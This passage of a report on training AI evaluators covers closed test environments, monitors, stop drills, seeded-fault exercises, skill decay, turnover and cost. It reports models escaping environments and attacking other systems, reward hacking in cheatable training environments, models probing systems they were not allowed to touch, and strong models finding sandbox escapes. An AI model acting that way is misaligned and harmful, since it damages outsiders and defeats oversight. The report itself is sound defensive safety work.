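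A person reading the reasoning might have little chance of noticing such an error, since the error could make the text look better. A software check that keeps scores away from the reasoning would be more reliable, and Anthropic has added safeguards like this.

In another case at Anthropic, automated monitors flagged training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) that let the model cheat or did not work properly. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Flags were arriving faster than staff could deal with them. More training might have helped reviewers recognise real problems, but probably not if they had too little time to check the flags.

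To test the effects of such environments, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its closed environment and attacked other systems. The training used a high concentration of these environments, so the results can't be used to estimate how much harm a few missed ones would cause. OpenAI found a related problem in its real training. When the proper tools failed, models sometimes completed tasks by probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and were rewarded for it. This behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident.

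Some decisions look wrong only in hindsight. Anthropic trained two versions of the model that later published the harmful software package. Only the first was trained on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when it was legitimately blocked. The second did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. A better-trained team might well have made the same choice, because it would have seen the same small difference.

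The table sorts the main failures by what could have caught them. The answers are inferences from the published accounts. A "yes" for a trained person assumes they had time to check and the authority to stop the work.

| Failure | Could a trained person have caught it? | Would a technical barrier have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test machines left online (Anthropic) | Yes, by testing the connection from every machine | Yes, a network that blocks outside traffic by default |
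| Prompt that wrongly ruled out internet access (Anthropic) | Yes, by comparing the prompt with the result of that test | Only by making the statement true |
| Missing target and broken stop command (Anthropic) | Yes, by rehearsing the whole task | Yes, software that ends the run when the target fails |
| Old decision to allow internet access (AISI) | Yes, by reassessing the risk for each new model | Partly, by limiting which sites agents could reach |
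| Warnings that did not stop the tests (OpenAI) | Yes, with clear rules on when to stop | Yes, an automatic halt |
| Correct flags dismissed as false alarms (Anthropic) | Yes | No, the monitors had already worked |
| Training that accidentally scored written reasoning (Anthropic) | Unlikely | Yes, a check that keeps scores away from the reasoning |
| Unknown flaw in the package service (OpenAI) | No | Only a second barrier independent of the first |
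| Leaving out tasks that taught a model to accept failure (Anthropic) | No, the evidence was too weak at the time | No |
| Biased reasoning by the model (Anthropic) | No, tests before release had not shown how serious it was | No, but a closed environment would have contained the harm |

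## What to teach AI researchers and how to test that they can do it

Many of the mistakes behind the summer 2026 incidents were missed checks or failures to stop in time. A course can therefore start from the tasks researchers perform and teach the check for each one. Anthropic has already written down some of these checks for the organisations that test its models.

### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

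On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had paused these outside tests after the incidents and resumed them with the new practices, which it also follows in its own tests.

By default, the evaluation environment has no internet access. Its only outside connection is to the model, and the access keys for that connection stay outside the environment, where the model cannot take them. Someone checks this setup before every evaluation. Before the first run, the tester also has the model look for weaknesses, first by reading the environment's configuration and then by trying to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The escape attempt runs under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second closed environment.

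The tester must also confirm that the task can be solved, because agents often look for another way to finish when a target isn't working. The prompt must name the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits, and it must phrase the limits as instructions. Anthropic's example is "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open, the first wording still applies, but the second is false, as it was in Anthropic's own tests.

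During the run, an automatic monitor checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic against the scope. If the model goes outside the scope, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person.

Anthropic assigns people to supervise the escape attempts and receive the alerts. The rest of the division below is inferred from what each rule requires.

| Rule | What software can do | What needs a trained person |
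|---|---|---|
| Verify that the environment is closed before every evaluation | Try to reach an outside address from every machine, and refuse to start if one answers | List the machines, and investigate odd results |
| Have the model try to escape first | Make many attempts | Supervise them, and decide which findings matter |
| Confirm that the task can be solved | Replay a known solution | Write the solution, and judge tasks that have none |
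| Phrase limits as instructions | Reject a prompt with no targets, actions or network limits | Decide what the limits should be |
| Monitor the run live | Watch every action and end the run | Define the scope, and judge the alerts |

Anything that must happen before every run is a good candidate for automation, because a person who has found the environment closed 200 times will eventually skip the check. People are needed when what to check changes from run to run. For example, a script can look up whether a fictional company's web address belongs to a real business, but a person has to recognize that the address needs checking.

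Judging alerts also takes skill. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag because reviewers had dismissed real problems. OpenAI puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue the flagged activity. Under rules it described in August, the safety, security and research teams receive an urgent page when monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a later system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. People may therefore take about 50 times as long to decide as the system takes to act, so the decision is the part worth practising.

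OpenAI has also tried to make disagreement routine. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, sets out early guidelines for the written safety arguments OpenAI wants before any advanced training run continues. According to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second team member looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Each senior reviewer can veto the run, and training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

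Neither Anthropic's rules nor OpenAI's August account mentions training staff to carry out what it describes. Google DeepMind, AISI, METR and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, do not appear to have published a course or a sign-off for evaluators, though any of them may train people privately. A team that wants a curriculum will have to write most of it.

### Six skills and a test for each

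Anthropic's rules cover hacking tests, but not spotting a hazard in a project plan, handling the files that a test produces, or deciding what to publish. The curriculum below adds these skills. Its pass standards are untested proposals.

| Task | Usual error | Exercise | Pass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a hazardous capability in a plan | Judging the project by its purpose | Sort 12 short fictional plans, four of them hazardous | Refers all four for review, and no more than two of the others |
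| Check that an environment is closed | Trusting the settings, or checking only the model's machine | Find a hidden connection in a practice environment | Finds it in two different layouts and records each test |
| Write instructions on scope | Describing the environment instead of setting limits | Rewrite a faulty prompt | A colleague who reads only the prompt can say what is allowed |
| Handle weights, data and results | Treating results as ordinary text | Send a colleague what they need from a folder of dummy files | The colleague can do the work, and no planted secret leaves the folder |
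| Decide what to publish | Reviewing the paper and forgetting the code and data | Plan the release of a fictional study | Considers every item separately and consults someone |
| Stop and report | Waiting until certain | Respond to an ambiguous alert during a harmless run | Stops within ten minutes, keeps the records and reaches the right person |

The first exercise limits false alarms because a trainee could otherwise catch every hazard without using any judgement, by referring every plan for review. Too many referrals also leave reviewers less time for the real hazards. The hazardous plans should have respectable purposes, like the drug discovery project that Urbina and his co-authors repurposed to design toxic molecules. For example, a plan might aim to help farmers by training a model to predict which changes make a crop virus spread.

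When a trainee tries to reach an outside address and fails, the environment could be closed, or the trainee could have mistyped the command. To rule out a faulty check, trainees should first run the same command on a machine that has internet access and confirm that it succeeds. Laboratory scientists call this a positive control, a sample that should give a positive result if the test is sound. Trainees should then run the command from every machine inside the environment, including the targets, and through any service that fetches software for those machines. The assessment should use two layouts, because a trainee who has found one hidden connection may just look in the same place again.

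Scope is harder to test because the trainee who wrote a prompt knows what it was supposed to mean. The trainee therefore gives it to a colleague who doesn't know and asks for a list of everything it permits. If the colleague thinks it allows scanning a neighbouring machine and the trainee disagrees, the prompt needs another line. The prompt should also tell the model what to do when the target disappears. This test can catch ambiguity, but a model may still ignore a clear limit.

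Researchers can expose sensitive material after a closed test by handling its files carelessly. A transcript of a successful attack contains the method, and sometimes a working password, but it looks like any other log and is easy to email. For this exercise, the instructor fills a folder with fake weights, invented transcripts and one harmless summary, then asks the trainee to help a colleague who is drawing a graph. The trainee should share only the summary, which is all the colleague needs. The trainee should also be able to say who can open each file, since people tend to keep access after they stop needing it. Anthropic has cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, which protects the weights even from researchers who haven't learned to handle files safely.

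Experts disagree too much about publication for there to be an answer key, but the instructor can still mark the reasoning. BlueDot distinguishes work that people should do openly, work that needs a controlled setting and experienced collaborators, and work that requires serious information security, perhaps even classification. A trainee could place each part of the fictional study in one of these groups, then defend the choices against a colleague who argues for more openness or less. BlueDot also notes that a defensive tool does no good unless defenders get it, so a trainee who withholds everything has not solved the problem. The examiner should fail a trainee who never noticed that the supplementary data was more dangerous than the paper, but not one who noticed and reached a different verdict on publication.

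People hesitate to stop a run because they are sure to lose work by stopping but unsure whether the danger is real. If stopping wastes one day of work and victims would lose 200 days to a real break-in, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real break-in exceeds 1 in 200. A tester who is 95% sure that an alert is false should therefore still stop. The supervisor should be unreachable during the drill, so that the trainee has to find the next person on the list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists detection and triage separately from investigation and from reporting to outsiders. A new tester mainly needs to do detection and triage well and hand over the rest.

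### One evaluator's path to sign-off

Suppose Ruth, a software engineer, joins a team that tests whether models can break into computers. She has never worked with a model whose safeguards are off. On her first day, her account cannot start a model without safeguards, and this restriction matters more than anything she hears in the induction. Anthropic is building a similar control to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its rules require.

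Ruth's induction covers a few past incidents, the team's checklist and the names of the people who can halt a test. Then she gets an exercise in which a model has to find a word hidden in a text file on a second machine. Nothing she misses can cause harm, because the model is an ordinary released one with its safeguards on, the machines hold nothing of value, and the only "outside" address they can reach is a team server that only records visits.

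Her supervisor has planted six seeded faults, errors put there on purpose to see whether she notices them:

- The target machine can reach the outside server, although the model's own machine cannot.
- The prompt states that there is no internet access and sets no limit.
- The fictional company in the prompt has the same name as a real one.
- The target switches itself off after an hour, and the run lasts three.
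- The command that ends the task reports success and does nothing.
- The results folder is open to the whole organisation.

Ruth finds the first three faults. She tests the stop command, sees the success message and moves on without checking that the run has ended. She never leaves the target running long enough to see it switch off, and she doesn't think about the folder, because by then the test is over. Her supervisor goes through all six faults with her the same afternoon. The three she missed all involve what happens during or after the run, which she paid less attention to than the setup. She now knows what to practise, which she could not have learned from a score of three out of six.

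The researcher tries again the next week in a different environment with different faults, and then in one with no faults. The fault-free environment is included because people who expect a planted error learn to keep looking until they find something to report. In real work, they must also be able to say when an environment is ready.

A perfect score at the end would be weaker evidence of Ruth's skill than it seems. Someone who misses 39% of such faults would still find all six about one time in 20. After 12 faults, someone who misses 22% would still have a perfect score about one time in 20. The supervisor therefore can't rely on the exercise alone and has to watch Ruth work, much as the mentors in the Kenyan laboratory do.

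Ruth's access widens in steps. She first watches a colleague prepare and run a real test, and says aloud what she would check next. She then runs tests herself on released models with their safeguards on. After that, she works with reduced safeguards in a closed environment while her supervisor sits beside her and speaks only if something is about to go wrong. The supervisor records a sign-off when Ruth has prepared several such tests without help and handled one surprise drill.

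Ruth's sign-off covers one kind of test, in one environment, with models up to a stated level of ability. It does not let her give a model internet access. A second person must be involved in that decision, because AISI's experience shows how easily a team can keep relying on an old judgement. The sign-off also does not apply at other organisations. For example, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes arrangements under which evaluators from METR and other outside groups work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, with their own protocols for scope and disclosure. Ruth would know how to check an environment there, but she would not know whom to call.

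The exercise is fairly realistic, since actual training environments contain many faults. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for broken tasks, wrong settings or ways to cheat. Instructors who need examples can copy faults from their team's own records.

### What phishing tests and checklists suggest about format

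The largest body of evidence on seeded faults comes from workplace phishing tests. Many employers send staff fake versions of the emails criminals use to steal passwords, and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system.

A hospital system sent ten different fake messages to more than 19,500 employees over eight monthly rounds in 2023, and randomly assigned the employees to five groups. Those who clicked in the control group saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw either a fixed page of advice or an interactive exercise with questions, each in a general version or a version about the message they had just fallen for.

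Training helped very little. On average, the trained groups clicked on phishing links 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The content of the message mattered far more. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that 1.82% of recipients clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. The compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference. People who had just finished it clicked about as often as people who had taken it many months before.

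One reason is that few employees read the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but did not finish it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the people who finished may simply have been more careful, but they suspect the lesson also helped, because people who finished the fixed pages did no better than those who closed them. That argument is only partly convincing, because finishing an interactive lesson meant answering every question, whereas finishing a fixed page meant pressing a button at the bottom. The interactive lesson therefore probably separated careful people from careless ones more sharply.

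Other workplaces have had similar results. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested 12,511 people at a US financial technology company and found that training had no significant effect on how often staff clicked on phishing messages or reported them. The click rate was 7% for messages that were easy to spot and 15% for hard ones. An instructor who compares Ruth's first score with her second therefore needs faults of similar difficulty in both exercises, because an easier second exercise could raise her score even if she hadn't improved.

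Training may work better for Ruth's team than it did for the hospital staff, who met the fake messages while trying to do something else and could leave the training page whenever they liked. Checking the environment is Ruth's job, and a supervisor goes through her mistakes with her. Everyone on her team also does the exercise, whereas the phishing lessons went only to people who had failed. Hundreds of employees who had avoided seven messages in a row had therefore received no lesson when they clicked on the eighth. Ho and colleagues say that live instructors who explain each person's misunderstanding might do much better. They doubt that this would be affordable on a large scale, but a team of eight could afford it more easily.

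Most studies that directly compare practice with reading or lectures are small. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists several. In a study of 40 people, a game improved their ability to spot fake websites, but standard training material did not. A short video made no difference in a study of 101 people, and in another study an instructor's lesson helped only when combined with on-screen warnings. People who practised on easy examples first did better than people who started with hard ones, which is a reason to start Ruth with faults she is likely to find. These results agree with those of the Brazilian cleaners' workshop, though none of the studies involved AI researchers.

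Some of the benefit of training may come from the reminder rather than the lesson. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) examined which parts of phishing training work. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, people who received training did no better than people who received only an email warning of consequences if they failed again. Threats are a poor choice for a research team because staff who fear punishment may keep quiet about real mistakes, but a checklist can provide a reminder at the right moment.

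Checklists have a mixed record. In 2007 and 2008, eight hospitals in eight countries introduced a 19-item surgical checklist from the World Health Organization. Deaths among their patients fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. When hospitals across Ontario later adopted surgical checklists, deaths at 101 of them went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications hardly changed. Neither comparison had a control group. The first hospitals had volunteered and prepared their staff, while many in Ontario were responding to government pressure, and boxes may have been ticked without the checks being done. Ontario's patients were also at lower risk to begin with, so there was less room for improvement.

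Pilots have used checklists since the 1930s, and skipping one can contribute to a fatal crash. In 1987, a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit skipped the taxi checklist and took off without extending the flaps. The crash killed 156 people. An automatic warning should have sounded in the cockpit, but it had no electrical power.

A checklist for AI tests should be short enough to use before every run, and testers should record results on it rather than tick boxes. A tester can write "Environment closed: yes" from memory, but would have to run the test or make something up to fill in the address tried, the machine, the time and the error message. Software can fill in most of these entries. The checklist should also include a test of the monitor, in which a harmless script does something forbidden to see whether the alarm goes off. A monitor can look fine on paper and still fail, as the Detroit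 crew's warning system did.

A team with only a few days for training should probably spend most of them on supervised exercises, use a checklist for steps that must happen every time, and limit lectures to what people need to know before they start. The phishing evidence also supports putting technical barriers first. UC San Diego reports that the researchers recommend two-factor authentication and password managers over more training.

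### Keeping the course current

A course can be out of date before it is finished because the rules it teaches can change quickly. Anthropic's August rules allowed tests with internet access in some circumstances. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that by October the company had cut live web access for its internal evaluations. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI barred internet access the same month, when it resumed training its most advanced models. An evaluator who had memorised the rules in early September would have been wrong about some of them within weeks.

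But the reason for the rules had not changed, and someone who had learned to ask whether a test needed the internet might have reached the October position early. Testing a barrier before depending on it, rehearsing the whole task and stopping when unsure are habits that do not depend on a particular model, so they belong in the core of the course. What a model can do, which safeguards are off, which escape routes people have found and who is on call all change, so they belong on a page or two that someone rewrites for each new model, with a date and an owner's name at the top.

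Some evidence suggests that teaching people to pause and think works better than giving them more rules. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 experiment by Jensen, Dinger, Wright and Thatcher that compared two kinds of phishing training. One gave people more rules for spotting fake messages. The other, called mindfulness training, taught them to pause and think about what they were being asked to do. Ten days later, the researchers sent a fake message asking for university passwords. People with the mindfulness training were less likely to fall for it than those with extra rules or no training. Including pictures in the material made no difference. This is modest support, because ten days is a short time and a phishing message is a simpler problem than an evaluation environment.

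Some habits will become inadequate as models keep getting better at finding unknown flaws. Trying an outside address from every machine catches a connection that somebody left open, but not an unknown flaw like the one in OpenAI's package service. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack its own closed environments. The models' findings, which few human testers could have matched by hand, included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated.

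Anthropic's rule that the model should probe the environment first already reflects this change. The tester then supervises the search by setting its limits, reading the results and deciding whether the environment is safe enough to use. Ruth will need some new exercises for this, though she would still be looking for a check that nobody made. A supervisor could give her a report from a harmless probe in which one serious finding is buried among 30 trivial ones, or one that describes the environment as closed although the probe never tested the target machine.

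## Keeping a team trained when people leave and join

If Ruth leaves, her team loses someone who can check an evaluation environment and hires someone who can't yet. How much this matters depends partly on whether newcomers have more accidents than their colleagues. Records of laboratory exposures can't show whether they do, so most of the evidence comes from other jobs.

### Whether newcomers have more accidents

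In Canadian records, experience looks like poor protection against laboratory exposures. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* covers 1,058 people affected between 2016 and 2024, whose median laboratory experience was 7.5 years. Most were technicians or technologists (74.5%), most worked in hospitals (56.3%), and just over half had a technical or trades diploma as their highest qualification. But in universities, students made up 44.6% of those affected. Median experience was 11 years in public health laboratories and no more than 5.5 in universities.

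These figures cover only people who had exposures. Nobody knows how many equally experienced colleagues had none, because Canadian laboratories don't have to report the make-up of their workforce. If nine in ten technicians at a hospital have worked there for over five years, most exposed technicians will be veterans even if beginners are several times as likely to have an accident. The records also count everyone affected, not just the person who made the mistake. The average incident affected about two people, and most of the 1,058 people exposed had inhaled something, so some of the experienced people may only have been in the room when a colleague made the mistake.

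The infection data are also inconclusive. The 36 people who became infected had a median of 4.5 years' experience, compared with 8 for the rest, but the study's effect size for this difference was negligible. El Jaouhari and colleagues described nine cases. Most of the people involved were highly educated, experienced or both, but four of the eight whose experience is known had less than five years.

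El Jaouhari, Atchessi and colleagues (2022), in *Multivariate analyses of risk factors associated with laboratory exposure incidents*, modeled the number of incidents per month from 2016 to 2020 and found no link with experience. However, they had only 57 months of data and used the median experience of everyone exposed each month. A month with two beginners and two veterans could therefore have the same median as a month with four mid-career technicians. The model did link incidents to human factors and to problems with written procedures, but its predictors were monthly counts of those causes, which tend to rise whenever there are more incidents to investigate.

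A study at a Japanese hospital gives a clearer answer because the number of staff was known. In *Do therapists with fewer years of clinical experience encounter more accidents?*, Maeda, Suzuki and colleagues (2020) followed 236 rehabilitation therapists over eight years. First-year therapists reported 158 accidents with patients, and the most experienced group, with up to 20 years, reported 126. The experienced group was larger, so the difference in rates was greater. First-year therapists had 1.15 accidents each per year, while the published rate for the experienced group is 0.44. (The paper's own totals give 0.58, about half the first-year rate.) The rate stayed close to one a year through the fourth year, so in this job the risk took years rather than weeks to fall.

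Research on other workplaces mostly finds that newcomers are at greater risk of injury. *Review confirms prevention system's message about injury risks and new workers* (Institute for Work & Health, 2019) reports that people in their first month in a job had three times the risk of an injury that kept them off work, compared with people who had been there for over a year. Four of the six better studies of sudden injuries found a higher risk in the first year. Claims Journal (2022) reports that first-year employees made 38% of one US insurer's injury claims in 2021, although only 22% of US workers had been in their jobs for less than a year in January 2020. If the insurer's customers had typical workforces, first-year employees made claims at about 2.2 times the rate of everyone else.

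Hiring experienced people does not remove the problem. *Job tenure and work injuries* (Bena, Giraudo and colleagues, 2013) studied 58,271 men in manual jobs in Italy. Even after adjusting for earlier experience in the same industry, workers had a higher injury rate in their first six months in a job than after two years. The rate was 41% higher for the youngest workers and 22% higher for those over 40. Similarly, an evaluator who joins from another AI company may know how to test a connection but not which machines the new team tends to forget.

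Risk can also rise well after someone joins. In *Occupational Sharps and Needlestick Injuries Among Physician Residents*, injuries among doctors in specialist training peaked two years after they started and again after four, possibly because they did more surgery as they advanced. An AI tester's risk could similarly peak a second time when they first work with reduced safeguards, perhaps a year after joining.

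It is unclear why newcomers get hurt. The Institute for Work & Health suggests that they may lack skills, be unfamiliar with the setting, be afraid to ask questions or get the more dangerous jobs. Training would help with missing skills and unfamiliarity but do little about who gets the dangerous jobs. None of these studies covered AI research, so a threefold risk is only a starting assumption for an AI team.

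### What turnover does to a team

If a team replaces a share *t* of its staff each year and new members take *d* years to be signed off, about *t* × *d* of the team is waiting for sign-off at any time. With 40% annual turnover and three months to sign-off, that share is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%. In a team of 20, that is two people on average.

Now suppose that the two unsigned newcomers each cause incidents at three times the rate of each of their 18 colleagues. For every 18 incidents the colleagues cause, the newcomers would cause 6, which is a quarter of the total. The figures in the table are hypothetical.

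| Staff replaced each year | Time to sign-off | Unsigned at any time | Newcomers' share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 months | 5% | 14% |
| 40% | 1 month | 3% | 9% |
| 40% | 3 months | 10% | 25% |
| 40% | 6 months | 20% | 43% |

The table is not a reason to sign people off faster, because a quicker sign-off reduces the number of people who count as new without making any of them safer. The Japanese therapists were still having accidents at nearly the first-year rate in their fourth year. Even if better training made the two newcomers as safe as everyone else, the team would still have 20 incidents for every 24 it had before. The other 18 people would cause most of those, which is a reason not to spend the whole training effort on induction.

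The unsigned share of a team can be much higher than average in some months. If all eight replacements arrive in September, 40% of the team is unsigned until December, and 12 people have to supervise eight while doing their own work. Growth has the same effect as turnover. A team of 20 that replaces eight people and adds eight more over the year would have about 17% of its members unsigned on average. The formula should therefore use the number of people who start hazardous work each year, divided by the size of the team. A company's retention figures are a poor substitute because they leave out people who transfer from other teams and visitors who were never on the payroll.

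### How fast skills fade

People who stay also need training, because practical skills can fade within weeks. *Impact of Face-to-Face Teaching in Addition to Electronic Learning* (Currat, Suppan and colleagues, 2022) describes a Swiss trial that taught 64 student paramedics to remove protective equipment. All took an online module, and about half also practised with an instructor for a median of 22 minutes. Straight afterwards, 33% of the students who had practised with an instructor did the whole sequence correctly, compared with 10% of the others. Four to eight weeks later, the figures were 24% and 3%. By then, the median number of errors had doubled in both groups.

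Resuscitation skills can decline even more sharply. In *Three-Month Retention of Basic Life Support with an Automated External Defibrillator*, 57% to 59% of laypeople passed a test right after their course, but only 11% passed three months later. To pass, they had to perform all 17 steps correctly. If the steps were independent, a drop in reliability from about 97% to 88% per step would be enough to explain this. On that assumption, people still remembered most of what they learned, but one missed step can be enough to cause harm. The same applies to checking an evaluation environment, where missing one machine can defeat the purpose of checking the others.

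Other skills last longer. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* found that a year after learning to stitch under a microscope, beginners kept about 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors, though the estimate for errors is very uncertain. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, skill in defibrillation and emergency airway care declines four to six months after training, while skill in inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year.

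A written quiz may miss a decline in practical skill. In *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay*, trainees who returned for a second refresher after two months had lower average practical scores than at the first (14.8, down from 16.3) but higher knowledge scores (17.6, up from 16.6). A team that renews sign-offs with multiple-choice questions could wrongly conclude that everyone is still competent.

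### How often to repeat training

No single retraining interval has clear support. *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* notes that some studies found skills intact after 14 months and others found a decline after six. There is better evidence for spreading training over several sessions. Lee (2026), in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, reviewed 20 studies and concluded that people generally retain more this way than from a single session. Few of the studies followed people for long, and many had design weaknesses.

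The right interval probably also depends on how often people use the skill. *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Competency Retention Among Registered Nurses* found that knowledge scores differed significantly between retests for nurses on general wards but not for nurses in critical care. It suggests adding short, frequent refreshers, matched to risk, to the usual two-year certification. Two years is too long for some skills, since *First aid skill retention of first responders within the workplace* found that many first-aid skills had already deteriorated 30 days after training.

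For an AI team, this evidence favours short exercises over one long annual course. A tester who checks environments every week gets plenty of practice but may start cutting corners, so a supervisor should occasionally watch a real check. The same tester may never have to stop a dangerous run, so that skill needs drills. A reasonable schedule would be a ten-minute stop drill every three months and a new environment with seeded faults every six. These intervals are a judgement based on evidence about medical skills, and a team should shorten them if people start failing. The annual refresher that US law requires for select agents is better treated as a minimum, at least for emergencies.

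People also need retraining after a long absence. The *Infravec2 guidelines*, written for European laboratories that keep insects infected with dangerous pathogens, suggest a refresher for trained staff who have not worked in the facility for, say, six months. A tester returning after that long will have forgotten some of the routine and will face models built since they left. Repeating the sign-off exercise would deal with both problems.

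### What should stay when people leave

The best protection against a badly timed departure is to give nobody access to hazardous capabilities before they are signed off, even if the team is short-staffed. The *Infravec2 guidelines* require experience at containment level 2 before anyone works at level 3. Newcomers to level 3 then shadow experienced staff for a set number of sessions and work under supervision, and senior staff verify their competence in every case. Before handling mosquitoes infected with less dangerous pathogens, people must show that they can handle uninfected ones. An AI team can enforce the same order by linking account permissions to the sign-off record, so that a manager with a deadline can't skip a stage. If permissions expire with the sign-off, people who leave the team or go on long leave also lose access they no longer need.

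Watching each newcomer perform the task may help. Wong, Yuen and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting needlestick and sharp injuries in healthcare*, examined 1,076 injuries at a Hong Kong hospital, 40% of them among staff with less than a year's experience. Over half of the injuries among interns involved devices with a safety mechanism, but in 94% of those cases the intern had not activated it properly. From 2019, nurses coached each new intern and had them demonstrate every technique. By 2023, injuries among interns per patient day had fallen by 44%. But the hospital had also introduced safer devices, and its published rates imply that injuries among all other staff fell by 30%, so the coaching may explain only part of the improvement.

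Written procedures preserve the knowledge of someone who leaves only if somebody keeps them up to date. Each procedure needs a named owner and a deputy, and a successor should accept the job before the owner leaves. The best time to find gaps is while the owner is still there. Suppose Ruth's successor, Daniel, prepares a test using only her written procedure while she watches without helping. Whenever he has to ask a question, she adds the missing information to the procedure. She might add, for example, that one server needs a separate check because it restarts with its old settings.

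Experiments that are still running when someone leaves need their own handover. Some of the runs in Anthropic's incidents took more than a day of active work, so a run can easily continue after the person responsible for it has left. Ruth should list every run, scheduled job, environment and outside connection she is responsible for, and who receives the alerts from each. Daniel then repeats the connection test himself, because the most dangerous mistake he could make is to rely on her belief that the environment is closed. He also triggers a harmless alert to confirm that it reaches him instead of Ruth. If he can't take over a run before she leaves, they should stop it.

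Ruth's training record should go with her when she leaves. It should list the tasks she performed, the kind of environment, the level of model and safeguards, and who watched her and when. None of this has to reveal a confidential model or result. Her next employer could use the record to skip lessons she doesn't need, but should still watch her work before signing her off.

Contractors and visiting fellows should meet the same standard as permanent staff, because an open connection does the same damage whoever overlooks it. If sign-off takes three months, a fellow who visits for three months will not be signed off at any point in the visit. Four such fellows in a row would leave the team with a member who isn't signed off for a full year, even if no permanent staff leave. The laboratory could give fellows work that needs no hazardous access, pair them with a signed-off colleague throughout,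 or offer a narrower sign-off for one task in one environment, which might take two weeks. The host should settle on an option before the fellow arrives.

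## Training under cost and time pressure

Coaching newcomers, running drills and handing over experiments all take time that a team could spend on research. When money or time runs short, employers may buy less training, and people may skip steps they already know. A course can do little about skipped steps, because a tester who leaves out the connection test to meet a deadline already knows how to do it.

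### When training pays for itself

Training is worth paying for when its yearly cost per person is below *p* × *e* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that a person causes an incident in a given year, *e* is the share of incidents that the training prevents, and *L* is the loss from one incident. If *p* is 1%, *e* is 30% and *L* is $500,000, the training is worth up to $1,500 per person per year. These figures are illustrative, because no published study appears to have measured *p* or *e* for AI research.

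Employers often bear only part of the loss. If an employer bears a fifth of it, the limit falls to $300. A course that costs $1,000 would then be worthwhile overall but lose the employer money, which helps explain why firms may train too little. In AI research, much of the harm falls on outsiders, such as the companies that models broke into during tests.

Courts can shift some of that loss back to developers. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. These allegations are unproven, but developers who expect penalties for such accidents have more reason to pay for prevention.

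The rule is hardest to apply to rare disasters. If an incident would cost $50 million and each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it in a year, the limit is still $1,500. But a team of 20 would have such an incident only about once every 500 years, so its managers could cancel the training and see no difference for the rest of their careers.

Time pressure also lowers *e*. If people skip half of the checks they learned, the training might prevent 15% of incidents instead of 30%, and the limit would fall to $750. Extending a rushed team's deadline may help more than improving its training.

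### What courses cost

Hands-on biosafety courses can cost more than $2,500. UC Irvine's *BSL-3 4-day Laboratory Training*, in which people practise in a level 3 laboratory without handling anything hazardous, costs $2,660 for academics and $2,795 for company staff. HSE's *Biosafety*, a five-day course from Britain's workplace safety regulator, costs £2,865. Online courses are far cheaper. For example, CITI Program's *Initial Biosafety Training* costs $110.

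Training costs include time away from work as well as fees. If a trainee's time costs the employer $600 a day, four days away bring the total cost of the Irvine course to about $5,060. If the course saves $1,500 a year, its benefits would have to last more than three years to cover that cost, and many practical skills fade much sooner. Even a $110 online course would cost more than it saves if it prevented only 2% of incidents, because that reduction would be worth $100.

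Training programmes in poorly funded laboratories and health services have looked for ways to cut costs. *The evolutionary journey to a new normal for learning and capacity building* (Bonkoungou, Mosha and colleagues, 2025) reports that the World Health Organization's African office spent about $77 per person per hour on in-person courses in disease surveillance. Its later online sessions on health emergencies cost $3 to $4. The evaluation relied on what participants said about their own knowledge, so it can't show whether the cheaper sessions changed how anyone worked.

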